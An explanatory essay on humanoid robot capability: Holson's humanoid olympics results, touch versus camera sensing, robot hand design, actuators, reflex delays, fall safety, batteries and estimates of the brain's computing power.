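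Another commenter compared this with language. Sceptics had long argued that a machine could not master language from text alone, without experience of the things that words refer to. Brooks admits in his own essay that language models did this, and that it surprised him.

His prediction was at least clear enough to test. When a reader asked whether a slow robot might still be useful, he answered that current approaches would not learn the tasks at all, and that speed wasn't the issue.

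### Fifteen chores

A colleague, Benjie Holson, set the test in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* in September 2025. It had 15 challenges, three in each of five events. Robots had to work without human control and be filmed in one continuous video at normal speed. They could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He chose tasks he thought current methods could not manage. According to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he thought spreading peanut butter and wiping glass required force feedback, while using a key and turning a sock inside out required a hand with many fingers.

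The table gives the results after the first few months. "Done" means that Physical Intelligence's robot did it.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
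| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done with two grippers |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-poop bag: done | Peel an orange: only with a metal tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

Physical Intelligence entered 11 tasks and completed ten within the rules. It didn't count the eleventh, the orange, as a success because of the tool. Scientific American's count of 11 completed tasks seems to include the orange.

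The company's robots had cameras, simple two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. They needed about eight hours of new training data to learn to turn the sock. The company thought the sandwich was harder than the key because the robot has to scoop with a knife and then spread with delicate force. Holson had ranked the key as harder. Holson had also expected both tasks to require force sensing, and afterwards wrote, "I was wrong on all those counts."

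The results also count against Brooks. His essay mentioned two of Holson's tasks as examples, and within three months a robot had done one of them, cleaning peanut butter off its own hand. The robot failed at the other, the dress shirt task, because its gripper didn't fit into the sleeve, a problem that more touch sensors would not have solved.

His criticism of Figure and Tesla is more defensible. Physical Intelligence trained its robots by teleoperation, so the recordings contained the robots' own movements as well as pictures. Learning from videos of people is harder because they don't record the motor commands a robot would need. Such videos still seem useful as a supplement. Harvey (2025), in *The Robot Olympics Are Here*, reports that when Physical Intelligence trained its models further with these videos included, performance roughly doubled in a set of situations that only the human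 videos had covered.

In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era also peeled the orange, without tools and 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It was also 25% faster at unlocking and 30% faster with the sock. A better hand, better sensors or a better model could each explain the faster times.

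### How a camera can see force

A camera can't measure force, but it can show the effects of force. Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics both put a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers. When the gripper closes on an object, the rubber on its fingers bends, and the object may bend too. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening. Holson told Scientific American that this works far better than he had expected.

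The physics is that of a spring. For small forces, the bending is proportional to the force:

$$F = k\,d$$

Here $F$ is the force, $d$ is how far the material bends and $k$ is its stiffness. If a rubber fingertip bends one millimetre for each newton, and the camera can detect a movement of half a millimetre, it can reveal changes in force of about half a newton. This is enough to tell whether a knife is pressing on bread, but not to detect the weight of a house key, which is about a tenth of a newton. The network learns from the recordings that when the bread looked squashed, the operator eased off next, and it doesn't have to calculate any forces to do so.

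A robot may also be able to detect an object from the positions of its joints. If the controller tells a gripper to close completely and the fingers stop two centimetres apart, something is between them. But Brooks told a commenter that sensing in the motors alone would not be enough, and that some sensing has to happen in the material that touches the object.

Soft materials can also reduce the need for sensing. Oliver, the researcher who commented on the match videos, wrote that his group's soft robot hand handles objects for long periods without sensors, even when the direction of gravity changes. A soft finger moulds to an object and spreads the load, so the controller can be less accurate about force. This replaces part of what touch does in people, and it costs very little.

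Judging force from camera images has limits that more training will not remove. Stiff materials bend too little to see. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can follow vibrations only up to about 15 cycles a second, far below the range in which the skin's vibration receptors are most sensitive. So the camera may show that a glass has slid, but it will not record the faint vibration that gives a person early warning. Objects can also block the camera's view. Harvey notes that the dog-poop bag covers the wrist cameras at the worst possible moment. Physical Intelligence's robot completed that task anyway, so a short loss of sight does not always cause failure.

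### Keys in a pocket

Brooks's best example in his replies to readers was reaching into an inner pocket of his bag. He can't see inside it at any point, but he can recognise the objects there and pull out the one he wants, or sometimes two or three of them. He says many factory workers do this sort of thing all the time. Scientific American asked Holson how a robot could find keys in a pocket without touch, and he said nobody knows yet.

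Physical Intelligence's robot avoided this problem in the task with keys. It took its key from a table, in full view, and used both grippers to turn it around. Holson had wanted someone to drop a ring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's gripper, so that it would have to pick out the right key while holding them all. No one had claimed the one-handed version when Holson set his next round.

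A robot could empty the pocket onto a table and look, which would work for keys but not for a nut behind a washing machine. It could use a small camera in its fingertip, but that would show only what the finger was already touching. The case for some kind of touch is strongest when the hand is out of sight, because the robot then has to learn about objects by contact.

*AI Could Do That Blindfolded* describes a four-fingered robot hand that turns objects in its grip without a camera. It has 16 touch sensors, three on each finger and four on the palm, and each detects only whether something is touching it. A human hand has about a thousand times as many touch fibres, and each signals far more than whether there is contact. Turning one object is much easier than finding a key among coins, but the result makes it doubtful that robots need touch nearly as rich as a human's.

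Each of those sensors cost about $12. A complete camera costs roughly the same, Mike Xia says in Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*. But sensors that measure forces and twisting accurately cost thousands of dollars and are hard for small teams to install. Xia thinks developers rely on cameras mainly because cameras are cheap and easy to use, not because developers are convinced that cameras are enough. If he is right, the scarcity of touch sensors in today's robots is poor evidence that robots don't need them.

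### Robots that feel

The most direct way to find out what touch adds is to compare robots that have it with similar robots that don't. Engineers have done this using a handheld gripper that records force and video while a person uses it. Robots trained on the recordings wiped a whiteboard, skewered a courgette and inserted a light bulb. They controlled their forces reliably and outperformed versions that lacked either force sensing or compliance, the ability to give way when pushed. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from gentler control of the arm rather than from touch. The three tasks were also chosen to depend on force, so the difference would probably be smaller for a task like folding towels.

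Figure has added touch sensing since Brooks criticised it for relying on video. Its Helix 02 system, presented in early 2026, uses palm cameras and touch sensors, and the company credits the combination for the robot's dexterity. The palm cameras help when the hand blocks the view from the head, and the touch sensors help once the fingers have closed.

Amazon's Vulcan robot already uses touch at work. Its controller uses force sensors to measure how hard the arm is pushing and how firmly it is holding an item. Vulcan puts items into the compartments of storage pods and takes them out. The compartments are often partly full, so the arm has to push things aside without crushing them, in places where a camera sees little. A single fixed grip is impractical for such a range of items, since a squeeze that suits a book would burst a bag of sweets. When Vulcan can't handle an item, which is rare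 according to Rivière and Denain, it requests human help.

Vulcan shows that force sensing can survive daily commercial use, and that a few force readings can be enough for a varied but narrow job. Its reliability of over 99% can't be credited to touch alone, because Amazon also designed the pods, keeps people out of the way and gives the arm only one kind of job.

### What the first round left open

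Reliability is a larger gap than the list of completed chores suggests. At Physical Intelligence's average success rate of 52%, a robot would finish a household job made up of three such tasks only about 14% of the time, if success in one didn't affect the next:

$$0.52^3 \approx 0.14$$

The company said it had not done everything it could to raise the rate, and that training by trial and error might help. Some failures may come from the lack of touch, but others surely come from bad aim or a poor choice of movement. An average over so many tasks doesn't show how many failures each cause produced.

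New objects and conditions are another problem. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different sock, on a different table or in different light. Touch would help somewhat with changes in light, because a sock feels the same in the dark. But touch sensors add another source of variation, because a worn or greasy fingertip gives different readings from a clean one.

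Speed matters more in some tasks than in others. A robot that takes five times as long as a person to unlock a door with a key can still get through it. Brooks was inconsistent about speed. He told one reader that the promise of humanoid robots was to match all human dexterity at human speed, but later told another that he wasn't arguing about speed.

Holson's second round, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, includes several tasks that a slow robot can't do, such as catching an egg tossed from at least three feet away. If the egg arrives at 3 metres a second and the hand moves back 10 centimetres while stopping it, the catch takes about 70 milliseconds. People need about 100 milliseconds to adjust their grip after contact, so touch comes too late to guide the catch. They have to predict where the egg will land and how to cushion it. A robot with cameras can in principle do the same, provided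 its arm is fast enough.

Other new tasks require hammering in a nail, throwing a yo-yo and putting a cover on a duvet, for which the robot may take up to 46 minutes. Readers had complained that the first round's cleaning was mostly for show, with the robot waving a sponge around. Holson therefore added a large ketchup spill that the robot must clean up without leaving residue. This tests force better, because a sponge that barely touches the counter will leave it dirty.

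In the new round, touch is most likely to help with the task of holding a paperback and turning to page 67. A page is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, and the thumb separating it from the next one hides it from view. People can feel whether they have one page or two. A camera-only robot might do the task by turning pages, reading the number and going back when it had skipped one. Holson thought this task might not be very difficult, but he had become less confident in his guesses.

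## Hands, muscles, reflexes and energy

Turning to page 67 also takes a thumb that can slide sideways while the fingers hold the book. *Neural bases of hand synergies* (Santello, Baud-Bovy and Jörntell, 2013) counts 27 bones in the human hand and 36 muscles that move it. Half of the muscles are in the hand. The rest are in the forearm and pull the fingers by long tendons, so the fingers can be strong without being thick.

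Each finger can bend at three joints and swing sideways at the knuckle, so it has four degrees of freedom. The thumb has at least four too, which brings the five digits to about 20. In *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*, Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025) count about 24 for the whole hand because the palm can also fold. Santello and colleagues leave out the palm but include the wrist and forearm rotation, and get 23 or 24.

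These movements are only partly independent. One forearm muscle bends all three joints of a finger, and most people can't curl the ring finger without moving its neighbours. But if one muscle fails, the others can't fully replace it. In an experiment that Fabisch and colleagues cite, less than 5% of the forces an index finger can exert would remain available no matter which muscle failed.

### A few patterns cover most grasps

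A hand synergy is a pattern in which many joints move together. Santello (1998), in *Postural Hand Synergies for Tool Use*, asked people to shape the right hand as if to grasp and use 57 familiar objects, which they only imagined. The experiment recorded 15 joint angles of the fingers and thumb for each posture. A statistical method, principal components analysis, then found the single pattern that accounted for most of the differences between postures, then the pattern that accounted for most of what was left, and so on. With two patterns, a posture is roughly

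$$h \approx \bar{h} + c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2$$

where $h$ is the list of 15 angles, $\bar{h}$ is the average posture, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the fixed patterns, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ say how much of each to add. Two patterns accounted for more than 80% of the variance. The main ones are simple movements such as opening and closing the whole hand.

Two motors could therefore in principle produce most of the shapes that people use for grasping, which would make a robot hand cheaper to build. But variance is a poor measure of importance. A thumb five degrees out of position adds almost nothing to the variance, yet it may miss the edge of a page. Santello also found that the small remaining patterns weren't random and carried further information about the object.

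The percentage also depends heavily on the task. *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality* compares experiments in which the leading patterns accounted for from under 65% to about 99% of the variation. The highest figures come from grasping plain cylinders and columns.

Using a tool takes more patterns than picking it up. In *Kinematic hand synergies differ between reach-and-grasp and functional object manipulation*, West and Hogan (2025) put sensor gloves on seven people. The participants first reached for scissors, zip ties, a screwdriver and bundles of cable, then used the tools to install the cables on a mock electrical cabinet. Grasping the objects took 3.5 patterns on average, and using them took 5.6. The patterns from picking up the screwdriver explained only 44% of the hand's movement in driving a screw, while patterns from the driving itself explained 92%. Scissors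 were the exception, needing about as many patterns for both tasks, probably because the handles limit how the fingers can move.

So a hand built around grasping patterns would probably pick up a screwdriver well but use it badly, unless the robot had another way to turn the screw. Engineers can give it a wrist that spins continuously, whereas people have to keep regripping the screwdriver because the forearm can turn only so far.

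### What extra fingers buy

Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers to see what different robot hands could do. They found no link between a hand's complexity and the number of ways it could move an object within its grasp. The correlations with the number of fingers, joints and motors were all about 0.2 or less, and none was statistically significant. But most researchers who had a complex hand used it to move an object in only one to three ways, and the hands may have been capable of more, so this is weaker evidence against complex hands than it seems.

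An object can move in six ways, along three directions and around three axes. One gripper with two fingers and a single motor controlled three of these movements by pushing the object against its surroundings, which served as an extra finger. A third finger steadies the grasp and lets a hand use a drill or a torch. Two hands with four fingers in opposing pairs controlled all six movements with only four motors each. Having more than five fingers may also help, since people born with six working fingers can tie their shoelaces with one hand.

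| Hand | Fingers | Degrees of freedom | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | about 24 | 36 muscles |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 5 | 24 | 20 |
| SharpaWave | 5 | 22 | 22 |
| Research hand with two opposing pairs | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| BarrettHand | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Simplest gripper in the review | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The wrist may matter more than the fingers. In another experiment that Fabisch and colleagues describe, volunteers took a standard test of hand function with parts of their hands or wrists held still. Removing two of the wrist's degrees of freedom lowered their scores about as much as removing 21 of the hand's, which left the hand able only to open and close. Fabisch and colleagues conclude that three fingers are often a good compromise and that robots almost certainly don't need five. They suspect that control is the larger obstacle, since surgeons can operate through simple remote grippers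 with no sense of touch. Surgeons do this with a human brain and years of training.

Robot makers are nevertheless moving towards the human number. In late 2025 most commercial hands had about six independently driven degrees of freedom and only a few had more than 12, according to the *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025). *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that a year later the leading designs, including Tesla's Optimus V3 hand, were converging on 20 to 22. It forecasts that simpler hands with 6 to 12 will remain in use for fast industrial grasping. One company's hand has 42, about twice as many as a person's fingers have, according to Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026). Boston Dynamics instead gave its humanoid Atlas hands with three fingers. According to TechSpot, the fingers rearrange to form a thumb-like grip or a broad paddle.

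Adding joints to a robot hand is easier than adding strength. Among the strongest tenth of men in their late twenties, grip strength reaches 662 newtons, about the weight of a 67-kilogram person. Healthy people pinch with about 70 newtons between two fingertips, while research hands are advertised as producing a few dozen per fingertip, according to Communications of the ACM. One research hand with 16 degrees of freedom can form every standard type of grasp, but the peak force of its fingertips averages only 2.14 newtons. That would be just enough to hold the dry glass in the earlier example, which needed 2 newtons from each finger, but not the wet one, which needed 4.

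Makers claim much more. Gasgoo lists a 290-gram hand with a 500-newton grip, though its motors sit outside the hand. Such numbers are hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that "fingertip force" meant six different measurements across the hands it surveyed, and that nobody except the makers had measured any of the specifications in its tables.

The same survey reports rare durability data for one robot hand. The silicone skin on two of its fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires in three fingers snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000. A robot that grasps something every ten seconds makes 2,880 grasps in an eight-hour shift, so this hand would need new fingertips after a shift or so and new wiring within three. Brooks wrote in 2025 that no one had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. This lack of strength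 and durability looks like a bigger problem for a human-level robot than whether its hand has 20 or 24 degrees of freedom.

### Muscle against motor

Published figures conflict on whether muscles or electric motors produce more power for their weight, and by how much, though muscles are often said to produce far more.

| Source | Muscle, watts per kilogram | Electric drive, watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
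| Fabisch and colleagues | about 500 | about 100 |
| *Soft robotic suits* | 400 | 600–700, motor with a cable as tendon |
| *Low Voltage Electrohydraulic Actuators* | 50 typical, 284 maximum | none given |
| *Compliant actuators* | none given | 94–112, motor with a built-in spring |

*Soft robotic suits* (2021) reviews motorised clothing that helps people move. *Low Voltage Electrohydraulic Actuators for Untethered Robotics* (2023) and *Compliant actuators that mimic biological muscle performance* (2023) present artificial replacements for muscle. Sources disagree about how motors compare with muscle, probably in large part because they measure different things. A muscle can deliver several times more power in one jump than it can sustain for an hour, and a motor has more power per kilogram if the weight of its gears, casing and battery is left out. *Characterization and Thermal Management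 of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) found that the actuators of miniature robots had on average 340% more power per kilogram than their biological counterparts, but this counted only the actuators, while muscle also performs the functions of the battery and electronics. None of these figures supports the idea that a lack of motor power is holding robots back.

A textbook figure for muscle force is about 25 newtons per square centimetre of cross-section when the muscle pulls without moving, and the force drops as the muscle shortens faster. Motors work best when spinning fast with little turning force, or torque, so robots use gears to trade speed for torque. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) describes a geared joint that weighs about 0.7 kilograms and, in simulation, sustains 25.8 newton-metres, enough to hold about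 9 kilograms at the end of a weightless 30-centimetre forearm. The joint has 68% more sustained torque per kilogram than a common commercial one, but the model predicted that a leg would jump only 8% higher with it.

Motors waste less energy than muscles, which turn roughly a quarter of the food energy they use into movement. *Soft robotic suits* gives an efficiency of 60% for a motor with a cable, counting from the electricity supplied. Gears alone can be much more efficient, and *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) measured about 90% in a 3D-printed humanoid's gearbox, with lower values at high torque and speed. The lost energy becomes heat, which *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) describes as a serious problem inside a sealed joint. A joint delivering 100 watts of mechanical power gives off 25 watts of heat if it is 80% efficient and 150 watts if it is 40% efficient.

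Muscle lasts longer than compact robot gears, mostly because the body keeps repairing it. Someone who walks 5,000 steps a day for 60 years takes about 110 million steps on the same two legs. The gears typically last about 10,000 hours, or about a year and a half at 20 hours a day. But a technician can replace a gear in an afternoon, so the shorter lifetime affects a robot's cost more than its skill.

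Artificial muscles might one day combine the advantages, but so far each kind has a serious drawback. Wires made of shape-memory alloy, which shorten when heated, deliver over a hundred times as much power per kilogram as muscle, according to *Soft robotic suits*. However, they are only 13% efficient and can contract just once or twice a second. Electrohydraulic muscles come close to natural muscle in power but run at 1,100 to 1,300 volts. In November 2026, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania presented a soft muscle for small, precise movements. DeGeurin (2026), in *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots*, describes a robot hand using it to strike piano keys harder or more softly. One of the engineers explained that strength and flexibility rarely occur in the same material.

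### Walking downhill without a motor

People walk partly by letting their legs swing. Brooks points to purely mechanical walkers that go down a gentle slope with no motor, battery or controller. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum while the body tips over the other one. Some energy is lost whenever a foot hits the ground, and the drop in height replaces it. If a 70-kilogram walker needed a slope that falls 3 centimetres in every metre, gravity would be supplying

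$$70 \times 9.8 \times 0.03 \approx 21 \text{ joules per metre}$$

or about 25 watts at normal walking speed. On level ground, a motor or muscle would have to supply only this amount, and the shape of the legs would do much of the work of control.

Tendons also save energy. When a runner's foot lands, the Achilles tendon stretches like a spring, and it returns most of the stored energy as the foot pushes off, so the calf muscle has less to produce. A tendon that stretches by 1.5 centimetres under a load of 4,000 newtons stores 30 joules (half the force times the stretch). *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) compared simulated people with simulated humanoids and found the largest differences in efficiency in movements such as jumping and squatting. Its explanation is that people use the elasticity of their tendons, although neither simulation included the forces of contact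 with the ground.

Today's humanoids mostly walk differently. According to Brooks, they are very stiff and balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into the legs whenever they start to tip. The classic method calculates the point under the feet where the ground's push balances the robot, and keeps that point inside the area the feet cover. Companies seem to have added trial-and-error learning to this method.

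The stiffness comes largely from the gears. A push on a robot's arm has to drive the gears in reverse to turn the motor, and the motor's resistance to being sped up grows with the square of the gear ratio. The rotor feels 10,000 times as heavy as it is at a ratio of 100 to 1, but only 36 times as heavy at 6 to 1. *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (2021) explains that high ratios had been the default since the mid-1980s, until flat, strong motors made a ratio of 6 to 1 practical. With so little gearing, the controller can also estimate the force on the joint from the motor's current, without a force sensor.

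Such a joint can imitate a spring. The controller measures the angle $\theta$ and its rate of change $\dot{\theta}$ many times a second and sets the torque to

$$\tau = k(\theta_0 - \theta) - d\,\dot{\theta}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the resting angle, $k$ is the stiffness and $d$ is the damping, which stops the joint from bouncing. To anyone pushing on it, the joint feels like a spring with a shock absorber. It can also do something a steel spring can't, because the software can change $k$ in the middle of a step. People change the stiffness of a joint by tensing the muscles on both sides of it, which is tiring.

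Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit went through this change. Older versions and their predecessors had fibreglass springs in their legs. A commenter on Brooks's essay, who apparently works for Agility, wrote that control had improved enough for motors to provide the springiness, and that this was easier to build.

Motors can imitate a tendon's springiness better than its energy efficiency. A motor that absorbs a landing can work as a generator and charge the battery, but it loses energy in both directions. If it is 60% efficient each way, only 36% of the energy comes back. A robot with imitation tendons can move as well as one with real springs, but it will need a bigger battery.

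### Why slow nerves make a brain predict

Nerves carry signals more slowly than wires do. Fabisch and colleagues give speeds of 35 to 70 metres a second for touch and 80 to 120 for proprioception. A signal from a muscle in the foot takes about 10 milliseconds to travel the metre to the spinal cord, and the returning command takes about as long. Passing the signal between nerve cells and building up force in the muscle add further delay. The human figures below vary with the limb and the task. Apart from the grip correction described earlier, they are typical textbook values.

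| Response | Typical delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Stretch reflex through the spinal cord | 25–50 |
| Longer reflex, partly through the brain | 50–100 |
| Correcting a grip after contact | about 100 |
| Correcting a reach by sight | 100–200 |
| Pressing a button when a light comes on | 200–250 |
| Robot hand: motor control | 1–5 |
| Robot hand: processing camera and touch data | 10–20 |

The robot figures are the time budgets that Communications of the ACM gives for dexterous hands.

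A hand that reaches for a cup at one metre a second travels 10 to 20 centimetres before sight can correct it. The brain therefore has to estimate where the hand is now from the commands it has already sent. If it only reacted to what it saw, it would be correcting an error from a fifth of a second ago, so it would overshoot and then correct the overshoot too late. Fabisch and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how much the brain relies on this estimate. When something unexpectedly blocked a person's arm, the muscles kept up the same pattern of activity for about the first 100 milliseconds, as though the arm were moving.

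A delay in reacting makes balancing harder. In the earlier example of an upside-down pendulum, an error grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda T}$ during a delay $T$. For a standing person, $\lambda$ is about 3.1 per second, so an error grows by about 36% during a 100-millisecond reflex, which is manageable. For a stick with its weight 10 centimetres above the fingertip, $\lambda$ is about 9.9 per second, and the error grows sevenfold in the 200 milliseconds a person may take to see and react. Few people can balance anything so short. A robot that responds in 20 milliseconds lets the error grow by only 22%, so it can balance the stick with a simple rule and hardly any prediction.

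Some of the cerebellum's work compensates for slow wiring, and a robot with fast wiring can leave that part out. Nobody has worked out how large that part is, and a robot still has to predict things outside its own body, such as where a tossed egg will land. The few milliseconds in the table also don't apply to the whole robot. A large neural network that selects movements from images can take much longer than the motor controller beneath it, which is one reason robot foundation models output a whole sequence of actions at once. The robot then has a version of the brain's problem, because it acts on old information. If a cup moves after the camera has taken the picture, the fast controller will close the hand accurately on the cup's old position.

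Another advantage of muscles is that their springiness has no delay. When a foot lands on a stone, the stretched muscles and tendons push back before any signal reaches the spinal cord. A motor imitating a spring responds about a millisecond later, which is soon enough for almost any household task.

### What happens when a robot falls

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot, and he says he once stood much too close to a Digit when it fell over. He argues that videos of people next to half-sized humanoids are misleading, because doubling every length multiplies the volume, and therefore the mass, by eight. He concludes that a full-sized robot has to put eight times as much energy into its movements as a half-sized one.

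The true figure is worse. Eight times the mass at the same acceleration needs eight times the force, but energy is force multiplied by distance, and the distances have doubled too. For a fall, the energy is

$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ the height from which the robot's centre of mass drops. With $m$ eight times larger and $h$ twice as large, $E$ is 16 times larger. In general it grows with the fourth power of size, so a robot that is only 50% taller falls with about five times the energy.

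A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 530 joules if it falls all the way down, as much as a 5-kilogram dumbbell falling from almost 11 metres. A half-sized copy weighs 7.5 kilograms and releases 33 joules, like the same dumbbell falling from about 70 centimetres. Real robots don't scale this exactly, since builders can make a large robot's limbs hollow or put the heavy parts low down. But Brooks notes that a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold when the mass grows eightfold, so a large robot may need proportionally thicker, heavier legs.

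A falling robot can injure people with its legs as well as its body. It drives its legs hard to regain its balance, and if it falls anyway, they may swing freely with all that energy. A metal shin could then hit a child standing well clear of the body.

A falling adult releases about as much energy as a falling humanoid of the same size, but sharing a kitchen with a person is safer, partly because people seldom fall and try not to land on anyone. Their soft flesh also reduces the force of a collision. The average force of a blow is its energy divided by its stopping distance, so a 50-joule blow averages 10,000 newtons if it stops within 5 millimetres and 1,000 newtons if it stops over 5 centimetres. Thick padding is a cheap substitute for flesh, but it makes hands and joints bulkier and traps heat from the motors.

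Wheels avoid much of the problem. A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright when its power fails, whereas a walking robot that loses power collapses. Suppose that the 60-kilogram robot has a heavy base, with its centre of mass 50 centimetres up and 30 centimetres inside the nearest edge. To tip it over, someone has to raise the centre of mass by

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} - 0.5 \approx 0.08 \text{ metres}$$

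which takes nearly 50 joules, a hard shove. It can still run into people, and it can tip if it lifts something heavy at arm's length or drives off a step. Brooks, whose company sells wheeled robots, expects machines called humanoids to get wheels for feet before long, two at first and later perhaps more. Two wheels side by side have to balance actively, so the safety benefit depends on having more of them or a stand that drops down.

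A wheeled robot could do most manual tasks in a flat, a hospital ward, or one floor of a house with stairs. For safety, Agility currently keeps its walking robots in a separate work area. This is normal for industrial robots, but it wouldn't work for a robot that helps someone get out of bed. Safety approval for closer contact will take additional time.

### Lunch and batteries

A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour or two. Body fat stores about 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and a lithium-ion battery pack stores about 0.2. If motors are 60% efficient and muscles 25%, a kilogram of fat still yields almost 20 times as much mechanical work as a kilogram of battery. Someone with 15 kilograms of fat carries more than six weeks' supply of energy.

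A humanoid's 10-kilogram battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, enough to run the robot for four hours at an average draw of 500 watts. The average draw is uncertain because standing at a counter, climbing stairs and carrying boxes use very different amounts of power, and the onboard computer needs power even when the robot is still. There are few independent measurements of how long the humanoids of 2026 run under a fixed workload, and an advertised running time means little without the workload. Joint efficiency matters as much as the battery. If moving the joints takes most of the power, raising their efficiency from 40% to 80% nearly doubles the running time without adding weight.

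Battery life hardly affects which tasks a robot can do inside a building, because there is a socket in every room, but it does affect how much work the robot gets through. To work the 20 hours a day that Rivière and Denain have in mind, a robot with a four-hour battery has to recharge five times in the remaining four hours. This allows 48 minutes for each charge, at about 2.5 kilowatts, which a kitchen socket in Europe can supply but an ordinary American one cannot. Swapping batteries would avoid the wait. A robot repairing a fence at the far end of a field would need a spare battery or a long walk back to recharge, while a person could keep working without a meal.

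## The brain's computing power and the dates drawn from it

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The computer in a humanoid robot can draw more than 100 watts, yet it controls a hand less well. Engineers have long wondered how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work. Anyone who knew the answer could use the falling price of computing to work out when a fast enough computer would be cheap enough to put in a robot. Several well-known forecasts of AI began this way.

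### From the retina to the whole brain

The best-known early estimate comes from a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because physiologists understood it better than the rest of the brain and because robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec treated each of the optic nerve's million fibres as reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

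$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

By Moravec's figures, the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying his estimate of the retina's computing power by that ratio gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

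Moravec thought chess supported his figure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined chess positions at a speed equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction, and a three-thousandth might have seemed just as plausible. Chess programs have since reached grandmaster level on mobile phones, so Deep Blue seems to have needed its speed more because 1990s chess programs were inefficient than because Kasparov's brain was powerful.

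Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also adapts to changes in light, anticipates where a moving object is going, and signals when an expected flash fails to arrive. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, redid the calculation with two neural networks that predict the signals of real retinal cells. The results implied $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. However, a robot only has to find the edges in a picture, which is easier than predicting exactly when each cell fires.

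Scaling up from the retina adds another uncertainty, because the estimate for the whole brain depends on what one counts when comparing it with the retina. The table applies Carlsmith's ratios to Moravec's figure for the retina.

| What is compared | Brain relative to retina | Implied figure for the brain, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000–10,000 times | $10^{12}$–$10^{13}$ |
| Energy use | about 4,000 times | $4 \times 10^{12}$ |
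| Volume or mass | 4,000–100,000 times | $4 \times 10^{12}$–$10^{14}$ |
| Synapses (connections between neurons) | 100,000–1 million times | $10^{14}$–$10^{15}$ |

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to this choice, arguing that the retina is a flat, highly specialised tissue and that neuron count would be a better basis than volume. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and materials, so it should maximise computation per cubic centimetre rather than per cell. This is a reasonable argument for comparing similar tissues by volume, but it doesn't show that the retina and the rest of the brain are similar.

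### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He compared his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to span the river, but a cleverer builder might need far fewer.

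His first method adds up the signals that pass between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends a spike through each of its synapses, and the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the cell on the other side. The estimate is

$$C = S \times r \times c$$

where $S$ is the number of synapses, $r$ the average number of spikes each one receives per second and $c$ the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of one spike. Carlsmith uses $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. A single addition might capture the change in voltage. The higher figure allows for the way the effect of a spike rises and fades, and there is a similar allowance for learning. He also budgets for the neurons' "decisions" to fire and gets about the same range.

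Carlsmith's figures are lower than some older ones partly because he uses a low firing rate. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) assumed about 100 signals per second and reached $10^{17}$ operations per second. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With one signal per second, Bostrom's estimate would fall to about $10^{15}$.

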